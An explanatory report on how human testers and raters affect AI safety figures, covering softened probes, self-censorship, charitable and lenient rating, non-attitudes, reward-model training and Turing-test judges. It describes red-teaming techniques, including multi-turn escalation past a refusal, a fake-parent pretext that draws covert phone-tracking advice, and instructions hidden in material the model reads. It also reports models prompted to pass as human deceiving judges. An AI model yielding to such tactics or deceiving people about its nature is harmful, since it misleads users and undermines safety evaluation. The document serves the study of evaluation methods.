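# Evaluator charity and self-censorship in human red-teaming and preference rating

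## How people test and rate AI models

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, depend on people to find out how those models behave, through methods such as red-teaming and preference rating. Red-teamers try to make a model produce harmful or forbidden output in order to find its weaknesses. Preference raters read two or more outputs and choose the better one or, in safety work, the more harmful one. Companies use the results to publish safety figures, decide whether to release a model, and train later models.

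Red-teaming and preference rating both depend on the judgment of the people who do them. Testers, who write the messages in a red-teaming exercise, may avoid the ugliest requests or give up at the first refusal. Raters, who judge the outputs, may read a sensible meaning into a muddled answer. A company that reports a failure rate of 2% may therefore have a safe model, a mild test or generous raters, and readers can't tell which from the figure alone.

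In Cold War red-teaming exercises, some of the US military's own forces played the enemy, and "red" stood for the Soviet Union (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*). Computer security specialists borrowed the method to look for holes in networks, and AI companies later adopted it to test their models. A US executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, mentioned red-teaming eight times. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) objected in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that the order did not specify who should do the testing, what resources they should have, or how they should report the findings.

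### A red-teaming session, step by step

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot and hires twenty testers for an afternoon. It gives them an instruction sheet with ten forbidden areas, including weapons, self-harm and covert surveillance, and asks each tester to hold ten conversations in which they try to make the chatbot break the rules.

A tester first has to pick a topic, and the sheet does not require anyone to cover all ten. Time pressure affects this choice. Feffer and colleagues examined six real red-teaming exercises and found that some testers with limited time kept returning to the same risk area because it was easy to get harmful output there. Topics that take more effort to attack may then get no testing.

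Researchers who assemble reusable sets of test messages also use their own judgement about what to include. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse such sets. One participant had filled a set mostly with requests for illegal advice because they considered fake news about celebrities less serious. Another had deleted 100 copyright requests from HarmBench, a widely used collection, after disagreeing with how its makers had labelled them. The interviews are direct evidence about red-teaming, but 15 of the participants were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the interviews are better evidence of research practice than of work inside the large companies.

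The tester in the example chooses covert surveillance as a topic and writes a probe, a message or conversation meant to test a model. In the opening message, the tester asks how to locate a girlfriend's phone without her noticing. The chatbot refuses and suggests talking to her.

When a model refuses, the tester can record the refusal and move on, or press harder. Many tests are designed to stop at the refusal. In the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 19 of the 22 practitioners worked only with single messages. One of the three who worked with longer conversations said that a model may reject a blunt request for bomb-making instructions but still supply them over several turns if the user conceals the purpose.

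Suppose the tester next poses as the worried parent of a sixteen-year-old. The chatbot explains how to set up location sharing on a family phone plan and warns against tracking anyone in secret. It then adds that the parent can switch off the alert that would appear on the child's screen.

Someone has to decide whether that reply is a violation, meaning an output that breaks the standard being tested, and the instruction sheet probably doesn't cover the case. Parents may have good reason to want location sharing, and the reply includes the warning. But the detail about the alert is exactly what the jealous boyfriend wanted two messages earlier. The practitioners in the interviews described the same trouble with replies that open with a refusal and then provide the harmful material. They also described the reverse, where a model answers a question about building a bomb with instructions that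 would never work. Some would count that as a failure because the model engaged at all, while others would count it only if the instructions were accurate and usable.

A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes a case in which the model was asked for the dose of a drug injection. The model declined to name one and then described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately grades this test strictly, so it marked many replies of this kind as failures even when they actively discouraged drug use, though another company could reasonably have passed them.

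At the end of the afternoon the company has 200 conversations and calculates an attack success rate:

attack success rate = probes judged to have produced a violation ÷ probes sent

The same chatbot can get different violation rates depending on how strict the markers are and how long the testers persist. If the markers find 14 clear violations, the rate is 14 ÷ 200, or 7%. If ten more replies resemble the one about the family phone plan, a strict marker counts those too and gets 24 ÷ 200, or 12%. If eight of the 14 clear violations came only after a follow-up message, testers who quit at the first refusal would have found six, for a rate of 3%.

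Attack success rates also depend on the number of attempts. If each attempt had a 7% chance of success and the attempts were independent (real ones rarely are), the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 1 − 0.93^15, or about 66%. Some published figures give the success rate for single attempts, and others give the chance of at least one success in several. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 8.5% for the new model and 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, on attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads while doing a task. Both figures are estimates of the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, so they aren't comparable with single-attempt rates.

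Lastly, the company chooses whether to publish every conversation, a few examples or only the percentage. Feffer and colleagues found no standard for this, and organisers published specific examples of harmful output in only three of the six exercises they studied. The researchers drew up a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise. Several concern the choices above: what threat the exercise covers, what incentives or disincentives the testers have, whether the work has a time limit, and who will see the report.

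### From a pair of answers to a trained model

In another invented example, this time of preference rating, a rater sees a request from a tenant whose landlord has kept the deposit, along with two answers. Answer A is fluent and friendly, and it states that the landlord must return the money within 30 days. Answer B is shorter and drier. It explains that the deadline depends on where the tenant lives and asks where that is. The rater's instructions are to choose the more helpful answer.

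The rater can trust the deadline or take the time to look it up. A rater who notices that 30 days cannot be right everywhere may still read the sentence as "about a month in most places" and forgive it. If the rater picks A, the company receives a record that A beat B, usually without the rater's reasoning.

The company collects many thousands of such records and uses them to train a reward model, which is a model that predicts which outputs people favour. The reward model gives every answer a numerical score. In the standard method, which goes back to work that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, the scores translate into a predicted choice:

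probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a))

Here *a* and *b* are the scores of the two answers. When the scores are equal, the reward model predicts an even split. If the untrained model gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 2, it predicts that raters will choose A about 27% of the time. Training applies a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. The rater chose A, so the penalty is 1.31. It would have been 0.31 if the rater had chosen B. To reduce the penalty, training raises A's score relative to B's, and it adjusts the scores for every other pair in the same way.

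The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. A rater's generosity therefore distorts the result only if one answer receives more of it than the other.

The reward model then replaces the raters. The chatbot in training answers many new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting point. No one checks the law on deposits during this process. If enough raters forgave the 30 days, similar answers get high scores and the finished chatbot gives more of them.

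Some public leaderboards use the same sort of judgement. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes, and the site uses much the same formula to turn the votes into a ranking.

### Who the testers and raters are

Anthropic states in a 2026 document that it uses crowdworkers from data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The same pool of workers can therefore supply both raters and testers. One person may also do both jobs, as in an early Anthropic study where several hundred untrained crowdworkers wrote the probes and judged the replies.

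Crowdworkers are only part of the workforce. Gillespie and colleagues describe employees on dedicated red teams, contractors at outside vendors (often overseas) and specialist security firms, in an essay that draws on their wider research rather than a single study. OpenAI asked more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Later that year, over 2,000 volunteers attacked large language models at DEF CON, a hacking conference whose organisers made room for novices and even children.

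In the red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, crowds worked against a time limit and reached the model only through its ordinary interface. Experts had more open-ended assignments, and some received a version of the model without its safety guardrails. Red-teamers can lack the expertise a subject requires. None of the 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had worked with anyone outside computer science on red-teaming, although one said that only a professional could judge whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate.

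### Automated testers and judges

Machines now do much of the testing and marking, largely because of the volume. One practitioner in the interviews helped run a competition that produced more than two million interactions, far too many for people to read. OpenAI uses attacker models, including one named GPT-Red, to write adversarial messages. It still uses human testers, and its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the company also tested the model on requests from real use and from human red-teaming.

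Automation moves the human choices to an earlier stage. For Anthropic's tests of long conversations, its policy experts specify an imaginary user's persona, objectives and tactics. A Claude model plays that user against the model under test, and the company grades each conversation against a rubric for the risk area being tested. If the experts specify a timid user, the test will be timid no matter how many conversations the model generates. People also set the grading standard. In its new test on influence operations, such as running networks of fake citizens online, Anthropic decided to count partial help towards a harmful goal as harmful.

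Automated judges can also be crude. One practitioner used three side by side and reported that the simplest, which searched for harmful words, produced many false alarms and misses. A rubric can also reward the wrong thing, such as length. On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers for clinicians, longer answers have more chances to satisfy the criteria, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. This adjustment lowered GPT-6 Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7.

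### What companies do with the figures

Anthropic considers input from outside testers when it decides whether to launch a model. OpenAI says it runs a programme of internal and external testing and fixes the weaknesses that testers find. Developers then publish the figures in system cards, which readers use to compare models.

Those comparisons often depend on small differences. When Anthropic tested two models without the instructions that accompany its consumer chatbot, Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 94.67% of single harmful requests, and the earlier Claude Opus 5 did so for 96.34%. Most of the gap came from questions about illegal substances, the area of the injection example, and a more lenient grader might well have closed much of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, also reports a rate slightly below that of Opus 5, again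 mainly because of illegal substances.

Safety tests vary in difficulty as much as in how they are marked. OpenAI builds its main safety tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. A poor score on such a test can mean only that the test was hard. For one set of attacks, OpenAI told the attacker models to defeat its past models. The older models were bound to do worse on this set, because the attacks targeted their weaknesses rather than the new model's. OpenAI partly addresses this problem by taking half of the attacks from an attacker that played no part in training the new model, and by running a separate test in which the attacker adapts to each reply. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests for forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. How much of that increase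 would appear on a new set of attacks depends on who wrote them and how hard they tried.

The same model can look nearly perfect or quite unreliable on a single subject, depending on the test. On suicide and self-harm, Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 99.30% of single risky requests, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of longer conversations, with a margin of error of 14 points. Both tests were run without the consumer chatbot's instructions. When those instructions were added, the results rose to 100% and 94%. The two tests measure different things, since one slip fails a whole conversation. Still, a company that had run only the first test could truthfully have published a figure above 99%, with little reason to suspect that the model did worse in longer conversations.

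## Charity, leniency, softened probes and self-censorship defined

A rater who finds a sensible meaning in a muddled answer is doing what people do in nearly every conversation. Philosophers call this the principle of charity, and those who developed it thought people could not understand each other without it.

### Why people read charitably

The philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine imagined a linguist who has to translate an unknown language just by watching its speakers. If the translation makes the speakers assert something absurd, the linguist should suspect the translation before the speakers. Quine wrote in *Word and Object* (1960), as quoted in course notes from Lander University, that startlingly false statements probably come from hidden differences of language.

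Donald Davidson gave charity a larger role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, an interpreter needs to know what a speaker believes to work out what the speaker's words mean, but also needs to know what the words mean to work out what the speaker believes. Davidson avoids this circle by assuming that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and consistent. If the speaker makes the same sound whenever a rabbit appears, the interpreter guesses that the sound is about rabbits, then checks the guess against what the speaker says later. Any single guess may be wrong, but the interpreter has to keep the general assumption because interpretation can't start without it. Davidson later called "charity" a misnomer because the assumption isn't a matter of kindness.

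Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, described how the habit works between people who already share a language. Speakers expect each other to contribute what the conversation needs at that point, which Grice called the cooperative principle. Its more specific maxims are giving enough information, not saying what you believe to be false or lack evidence for, being relevant, and being clear. When a remark seems to break a maxim, the hearer looks for something unsaid that would make the remark fit it. For example, a driver says, "I am out of petrol," and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't said that the garage is open or has petrol to sell, but the driver assumes both because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant.

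For Grice, this inference needs a premise about the speaker: there is "no reason to suppose that he is not observing the maxims". A rater testing whether a chatbot's answers are true, relevant and sufficient can't assume that they are in order to work out what an answer means. If the chatbot sends the driver to a garage that closed years ago, a charitable rater will assume the garage is open and give full marks to an answer that wastes the driver's walk. Grice warned of the same danger with people, saying that a speaker who quietly breaks a maxim is liable to mislead. He also considered treating conversation as a sort of contract between people with a common aim, but admitted that quarrels don't fit that idea comfortably. Red-teaming doesn't fit it well either, since the tester is trying to get exactly what the developer trained the model to withhold.

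Raters need some charity. "Take one with food" doesn't specify one of what, and a rater who refused to fill the gap would fail a good answer. Interpretive charity is a rating error when the rater reads an unclear or faulty output as meaning something better than its words and the rest of the conversation support. If the user has just asked about tablets, the rater can correctly read "one" as one tablet. The error is to choose the safe meaning when nothing in the conversation settles what was meant.

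### Five routes to the same mark

In the family phone plan example, a chatbot told a supposed parent how to switch off the tracking alert on a sixteen-year-old's screen. Five raters could all mark that reply harmless even if the rubric forbids help with secret tracking.

One rater assumes the sentence about the alert is meant for a parent and child who have agreed to share their locations and might want fewer notifications. Nothing in the conversation mentions an agreement, so this is interpretive charity. Another knows the rubric and understands that switching off the alert hides the tracking, but passes the reply because it also warns against secret tracking. This is leniency, which means seeing a fault but applying a looser standard than the rubric sets. A third skims the reply and never reaches the sentence about the alert. This is a missed error, a fault the rater fails to notice through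 lack of skill, time or information. Confident wording can make such faults harder to spot.

A fourth rater notices everything and concludes that the ban on secret tracking doesn't apply because parents are entitled to know where their sixteen-year-old is. This is an honest disagreement about harm, which the rubric allows because it doesn't mention parents. The last rater has no view on family tracking and clicks "harmless" because the form requires an answer.

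The company's records contain five identical marks, so someone has to go back to the raters to learn the reason for each. Asking them to restate the reply in their own words would reveal the charitable reading. Pointing to the sentence about the alert would probably change the mark of the rater who skimmed, and a reminder of the rubric might change the lenient rater's mark. Neither would change the mark of the rater who honestly disagrees, and that rater could give a reason for it. The rater without an opinion might well give a different answer next week.

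People often honestly disagree about harm, so a low harm score shouldn't be assumed to be a mistake. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to score the same 150 requests to an AI from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). They chose mostly borderline requests and told the raters to rely on their own values and judgment. Scores varied most for requests of moderate to fairly high severity, such as a question about which objects academic literature most often records in self-harm incidents. Men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower scores, and people with more experience of online abuse gave higher ones. But these and other personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation, while the content of the requests explained 27%. None of the low scores can count as leniency, because the raters had no rubric to depart from. The raters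 scored requests rather than red-teaming a model or judging its replies, so the study is evidence of how people differ about harm, but only indirect evidence of how they mark a red-teaming exercise.

Raters can also disagree because a rubric is badly written. In *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) borrow the example of a task that looks trivial: "Is there a dog in this image?" Raters need to know whether the dog has to be a real animal, whether half a dog is enough, and how to treat wolves. If the rubric doesn't cover wolves, a rater who accepts one is neither lenient nor wrong.

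### Telling a lenient expert from a weak rater

Signal detection theory, a set of methods psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, can separate a rater's skill at spotting violations from their readiness to flag outputs. Every output gives the rater some impression of harm, and the rater flags it if that impression is stronger than a personal cut-off, or criterion. In the standard account, which *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* sets out for students, the impressions from signal (violations) and noise (harmless outputs) overlap, so no cut-off catches every violation without also catching some harmless outputs.

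The calculation needs two rates. H is the share of real violations that the rater flags, and F is the share of harmless outputs that the rater flags.

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The quantity d′ measures how well the rater tells violations from harmless outputs, and c measures the rater's leaning. A positive c means that the rater tends to answer "harmless". The neuroscience paper *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* uses the same two formulas to separate people's ability to detect a stimulus from their general readiness to report one.

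Rearranging the formulas gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c, which allow a comparison between a lenient expert and a rater who is not very good.

| | d′ | c | z(H) | Violations flagged (H) | z(F) | Harmless outputs flagged (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient expert | 2 | 1 | 0 | 50% | −2 | about 2% |
| Weak rater | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 50% | −0.5 | about 31% |

If two raters each catch half of the known violations, a company that checks them only on those violations can't tell from the misses whether either one is generous. The difference shows up only on harmless outputs, where the weak rater raises about fourteen times as many false alarms as the other.

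The two raters need different treatment. With a neutral cut-off (c = 0), the expert's hit rate would rise to 84% and false alarms to 16%, while the weak rater would reach a hit rate of only 60%, with 40% false alarms. It is worth telling the expert to be stricter, but the weak rater needs training, more time or different work.

The formulas can't separate charity from leniency, because a rater who reads a menacing reply as harmless and a rater who notices the menace but lets it pass will both flag less and have a high c. Perception research has the same difficulty. *Perceptual Bias in Motion Discrimination*, a study of how people judge the direction of motion, treats c as formally a response bias but notes that changes in what people perceive can also shift it. Calculating H also requires knowing which outputs are real violations, and raters disagree in good faith about whether the phone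 plan reply is one. Models of rater severity partly avoid this problem by comparing raters with one another.

### Ratings with no opinion behind them

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave answers that were barely related. Many seemed to have no opinion and to have answered because somebody asked. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes.

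Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the ratings used to train AI models contain many non-attitudes. They distinguish these from genuine preferences, from preferences that people construct on the spot based on whatever they happen to notice, and from artefacts such as scoring a reply without reading it. Their evidence comes from two existing datasets: PRISM, in which people scored chatbot replies, and PluriHarms.

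They first looked for pairs of near-identical items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found such gaps in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs they count, and a much wider count in their appendix gives about 55%. Ratings have been similarly unstable in other fields. Elangovan and colleagues cite a study of recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed a rating when they re-rated the same item after a short interval.

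In 44 of the PRISM cases, the same person had scored the same reply to the same request more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of these as non-attitudes. One person had given the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers relied largely on whether they could think of a plausible preference about the content that would explain the scores. If they couldn't, they inferred that the rater had none. But a slip of the mouse would produce the same kind of inconsistency. They reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, which makes carelessness a less likely explanation but doesn't show what the raters were thinking. Since the researchers examined only inconsistent pairs, the 25 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are in ratings as a whole.

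PluriHarms contains no repeated items, so the researchers compared scores for requests with similar meanings. They used three pairs that a single researcher had judged equivalent, and in 16.7% of the comparisons the two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. But the full group of raters scored the two reactor requests about 15 points apart on average, so the wording may have made a real difference to how dangerous they seemed.

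The result with the most direct bearing on safety figures comes from sorting raters by consistency. For each rater and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated a ratio:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme ÷ variance expected in random groups of that rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means a person's scores within a theme vary as much as scores drawn at random from everything that person rated. On average, the more consistent half of the raters scored requests 13 points higher for harm than the less consistent half. The researchers also simulated panels of five raters and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of requests.

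Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more inconsistent raters in PluriHarms also tended to be more permissive, with a correlation of −0.65 between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score. One might expect errors such as scoring a greeting 10 one day and 100 the next to cancel out over many ratings, but here they didn't. If that holds generally, answers without an opinion behind them would make models look safer, much as charity does.

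The correlation supports this answer less strongly than it seems to, because the ratio can count careful distinctions as inconsistency. PluriHarms deliberately mixes mild and severe requests. For example, a strict rater might score five self-harm requests, in order of increasing severity, 90, 90, 95, 95 and 100, while a more discriminating rater scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Both give innocent requests on other subjects a 0. The strict rater's ratio will be close to 0 and the discriminating rater's much nearer to 1, even though the discriminating rater's scores follow the severity of the requests exactly. The discriminating rater also has the lower average, so raters like this could account for some of the link between inconsistency and permissiveness.

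The 18.6% figure is also hard to reconcile with the appendix, where Ghafouri and colleagues count 17 flipped labels when only the more consistent raters vote and 11 when only the less consistent ones do. Seventeen is 11% of the 150 requests, so the 18.6% must come from fewer requests or a different count, and they don't explain which. The simulation does show that labels from small panels depend a good deal on which raters are chosen. It can't show that the stricter labels are right, and the researchers accept that a consistent rater may be consistently applying an odd interpretation. They extend the argument to harm ratings in red-teaming, where a rater may have no basis for judging technical material, but they had no red-teaming ratings to test it on.

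### Probes that testers soften or never send

Testers can make a model look safer before any rater sees its output by softening their probes. A softened probe is a request for something less harmful than the test called for and the tester could have requested, regardless of how polite the wording is. The tester who posed as a worried parent wrote a gentler message than the one about a girlfriend's phone, but still wanted a way to track someone in secret, and got further. A softened probe would have been a question about how two adults can share their locations by agreement.

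Self-censorship is a tester's own decision not to send a relevant probe. The tester may send a softened probe instead, or nothing. Raters also censor themselves when they keep a judgement to themselves. A limit imposed by instructions, a contract or the law has the same effect on the test, but it isn't the tester's decision. Ignorance isn't self-censorship either. A tester who has never heard that a model may refuse a blunt request and then comply over several messages hasn't softened anything by stopping at the first refusal.

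Suppose the log of a surveillance test contains no probe about reading a partner's private messages. If the tester didn't think of the probe, the cause is usually ignorance. If the tester thought of it but wasn't free to send it, the cause is usually an imposed limit. A tester who thought of it, was free to send it and held back has self-censored. So has one who held back because they weren't sure the rules allowed it, although clearer rules would have prevented the gap.

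A red-teaming practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues about deleting HarmBench's copyright requests. Whether this was self-censorship under the definition above depends on whether those requests were "relevant" to the test. If the remaining requests served as a test of weapons advice, the deletion did no harm to the test. If the practitioner reported the outcome as a HarmBench score, the deletion was self-censorship, because readers would expect the score to include the copyright requests. The practitioner didn't delete them out of squeamishness, but the deletion would reduce the test's coverage, meaning how well its probes represent the ones it stands for, just as a squeamish deletion would.

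### Three hard cases

Suppose a painkiller is safe to take every four hours. A user asks how often they can safely take it, and the chatbot replies "every few hours". That could also mean every two hours, which is dangerous. A rater who passes the answer as accurate has been charitable, unless the chatbot mentioned the four hours earlier in the conversation. If the rubric covers potential harm, the rater should fail the answer even if they think most people would understand it as four hours, because some won't. The form may be at fault if it offers only "right" and "wrong". Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "unsure" option for raters who can't decide.

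In the next case, a company wants to know whether its chatbot will join in when a user abuses someone with a racial slur. The tester finds the slur distressing to type and writes "a racist insult" instead. This is both a softened probe and self-censorship, because the tester knew the word and the test required it. The chatbot may well react differently to the slur itself. If the instructions had banned slurs, the same gap would have come from an imposed limit. Grice's distinction between openly opting out of a maxim and quietly violating it applies here. A tester who reports the omission has still self-censored, but the organiser can then insert the word from a prepared list or give the probe to someone else. If the tester doesn't report it, the log looks complete.

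The last case is a rater who thinks a rule is wrong. Anthropic's strict test on illegal drugs counts many replies about safer injection as failures, and a rater might sincerely believe that such advice saves lives. The rating is accurate if the rater still marks the reply as a violation. Passing it is leniency, though the motive may be admirable, because the rater knew the rule covered it. It shouldn't be labeled honest disagreement, since readers of the published failure rate will assume that the raters applied the published rule. The rater can mark the violation and record the objection separately. A rater who marks it but hides the objection for fear of losing work has self-censored, even though the mark is correct.

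## Charitable judges in conversation tests

Since the 1960s, researchers have observed people interpreting machines generously, mostly in tests of whether a computer can pass for a person. In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, then says which is the person. The judge is both tester and rater, choosing the questions and interpreting the replies. Judges in these tests look for signs of a machine rather than for harmful output, so the results are only indirect evidence about red-teaming.

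### What users added to ELIZA

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations while storing almost no facts about the world. It scanned each message for a keyword and applied a rule attached to that word. It could turn "It seems that you hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you" by matching "you" and "me" and discarding the opening words. The rule worked the same way whatever words came between "you" and "me". If the program found no keyword, it replied with a remark such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

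ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum (1966) explained that this role suited the program because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies, "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Grice's driver, told that there is a garage round the corner, likewise assumes it is open. Users credited ELIZA with knowledge and insight in the same way, which Weizenbaum called "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

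Weizenbaum also thought this generosity had limits. People keep their image of a conversational partner as long as they can fit the replies to it, and a clever explanation for an odd reply may even improve the image. But the image can collapse when the explanations become too elaborate or contradict each other. Some of ELIZA's users were very hard to convince that it wasn't human, though Weizenbaum gave no numbers. He thought the crucial test of understanding was whether the listener could draw valid conclusions from what it had been told, not whether the conversation flowed. Users who simply chat with ELIZA never test this ability.

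### A contest that banned hard questions

The first Loebner competition, held in Boston on 8 November 1991, required its judges to go easy on the machines. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, had set up a prize for the most humanlike program. The organisers advertised in a newspaper for judges and chose people with no special expertise in computer science. They knew no program of the time could handle open questioning, so they limited each conversation to one topic. They also told the judges to talk as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile".

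*Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the difficulty of applying that rule. Shieber, a computer scientist who served as a referee, recalls a suggestion that judges should ask only what they might ask a stranger on an aeroplane. "Are there any zoos in Washington?" was acceptable, but "Is Washington bigger than a breadbasket?" was a trick question. The breadbasket question is much better for catching a machine, because answering it requires some idea of how big a city is, whereas a program can answer the zoo question with a stock line about Washington.

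Ten judges each talked to six programs and two people for about seven minutes apiece. Five of them mistook the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, for a person. Judges made that mistake about the other five programs in only three of 50 conversations. Weintraub had chosen "whimsical conversation" as his program's topic, so a nonsensical reply could pass as whimsy. When Shieber asked how to unmask the program, Weintraub first suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, and then repeating questions, but the rules forbade both.

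Shieber calls this trick "PARRY's finesse", after an earlier program by Kenneth Colby that imitated a paranoid patient. In a 1972 experiment, psychiatrists read transcripts of conversations with PARRY and with real patients, and did no better than chance at telling them apart. Their expertise didn't help, because psychiatrists expect unresponsive answers and non sequiturs from someone with paranoia, and they couldn't ask harder questions of a transcript.

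The 1991 count may slightly overstate how often the programs seemed human. The organisers had told judges that at least two of the hidden parties were people, and equipment failures left exactly two. A judge who mistook one of them for a computer therefore had to call at least one program human. Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, accepted that this could have happened in two cases. Judges also did not give everyone the benefit of the doubt. Three of them classed Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, as a computer, at least one because she knew too much.

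### Eugene Goostman's bad English

The Loebner competition later dropped its topic limits, but programmers could still build an excuse into the character. The 1998 winner posed as a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island, according to *Human-Computer Conversation*. Vladimir Veselov's team built Eugene Goostman, a program that posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa in Ukraine. Veselov explained in the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that Eugene could claim to know anything, but his age made it reasonable that he didn't know everything.

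The university ran its test at the Royal Society in London in June 2014. Thirty judges each had five minutes to question Eugene and a hidden person at the same time. The university announced that Eugene had convinced 33% of the judges that it was human, above the pass mark of 30%.

The published transcripts don't support that announcement. *Can machines think* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) prints the ten conversations behind the 33%, and the judge called Eugene human in only six of them. In the other four, the judge was unsure. Warwick and Shah counted these as successes because Turing had written about an interrogator's chance of making "the right identification", and an unsure judge hasn't made it. But the university had defined a pass as a computer being mistaken for a human more than 30% of the time, and by that definition Eugene scored 20% and failed. Turing had given the 30% figure as part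 of a prediction about what computers would manage by around 2000, not as a pass mark.

The judges also recorded what sort of person they thought they were talking to. Four of the six who called Eugene human took it for a non-native speaker of English, although in three of those four conversations it never mentioned Ukraine. They probably inferred this from clumsy lines such as "Where do you came from". The judges treated the program's faults as signs of a person, which is a clear case of interpretive charity. Eugene's age seems to have mattered less than Veselov expected. Only two of the six thought they were talking to a teenager, and Eugene stated its age in just one of the ten conversations.

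Most of the questions were gentle. The organisers had asked judges to stay courteous because some of the hidden people might be children. Several judges talked about the weather. One judge who mistook Eugene for a person was a robotics expert. That judge asked Eugene its height, weight, gender, age and qualifications, and what it was aware of at that moment. Eugene declined to answer half of these questions, and the judge did not press for answers.

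Harder questions exposed the program almost at once. In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, the computer scientist Aaronson asked an online version whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger. Eugene replied that it would have to think about it later. It said a camel has "something between 2 and 4" legs, and gave the same answer for an ant. Aaronson already knew that Eugene was a program, and the online version may have been an old one, so this wasn't a fair rerun of the contest. But Eugene's persona as a 13-year-old from Odessa doesn't excuse those answers. Veselov himself said the contest's conditions had made the task simpler.

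### Large language models with and without a persona

Better-controlled tests followed once large language models arrived. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 online workers, who took turns as judge and as hidden person. In each round, a judge had up to five minutes to exchange messages with a person and a program side by side, and then had to pick one as the human.

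The researchers told every language model to convince the judge that it was human, and gave it background such as recent news. They also gave some models a persona, telling them to write like a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. They included ELIZA to check that judges could spot a weak program. The table shows how often judges picked the program over the real person across 1,023 games.

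| Program | Persona | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | – | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges who can't tell a program from a person will pick the program as the human about half the time. Both models reached that rate when given a persona, and judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the actual humans. Without a persona, neither model reached that rate reliably.

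Five minutes allowed only a few exchanges, typically eight messages, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 online workers and a fixed length of 15 minutes. Judges picked GPT-5 with the persona 59% of the time, LLaMa with the persona 56% and ELIZA 17%. LLaMa's share was nine points lower than among online workers in the five-minute test, but the difference could be due to chance.

A language model also passed a smaller test in Finnish, held in May 2026 with 36 participants. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges had to give a verdict, a confidence rating and a reason after every question, so they couldn't wait until the end of the chat to decide. With so few participants, though, the result is only weak evidence of how much this requirement helps.

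### Did the judges' generosity produce the passes?

Critics argue that pass rates in conversation tests overstate what machines can do, because judges interpret faulty replies charitably and ask questions that are easy to answer or dodge.

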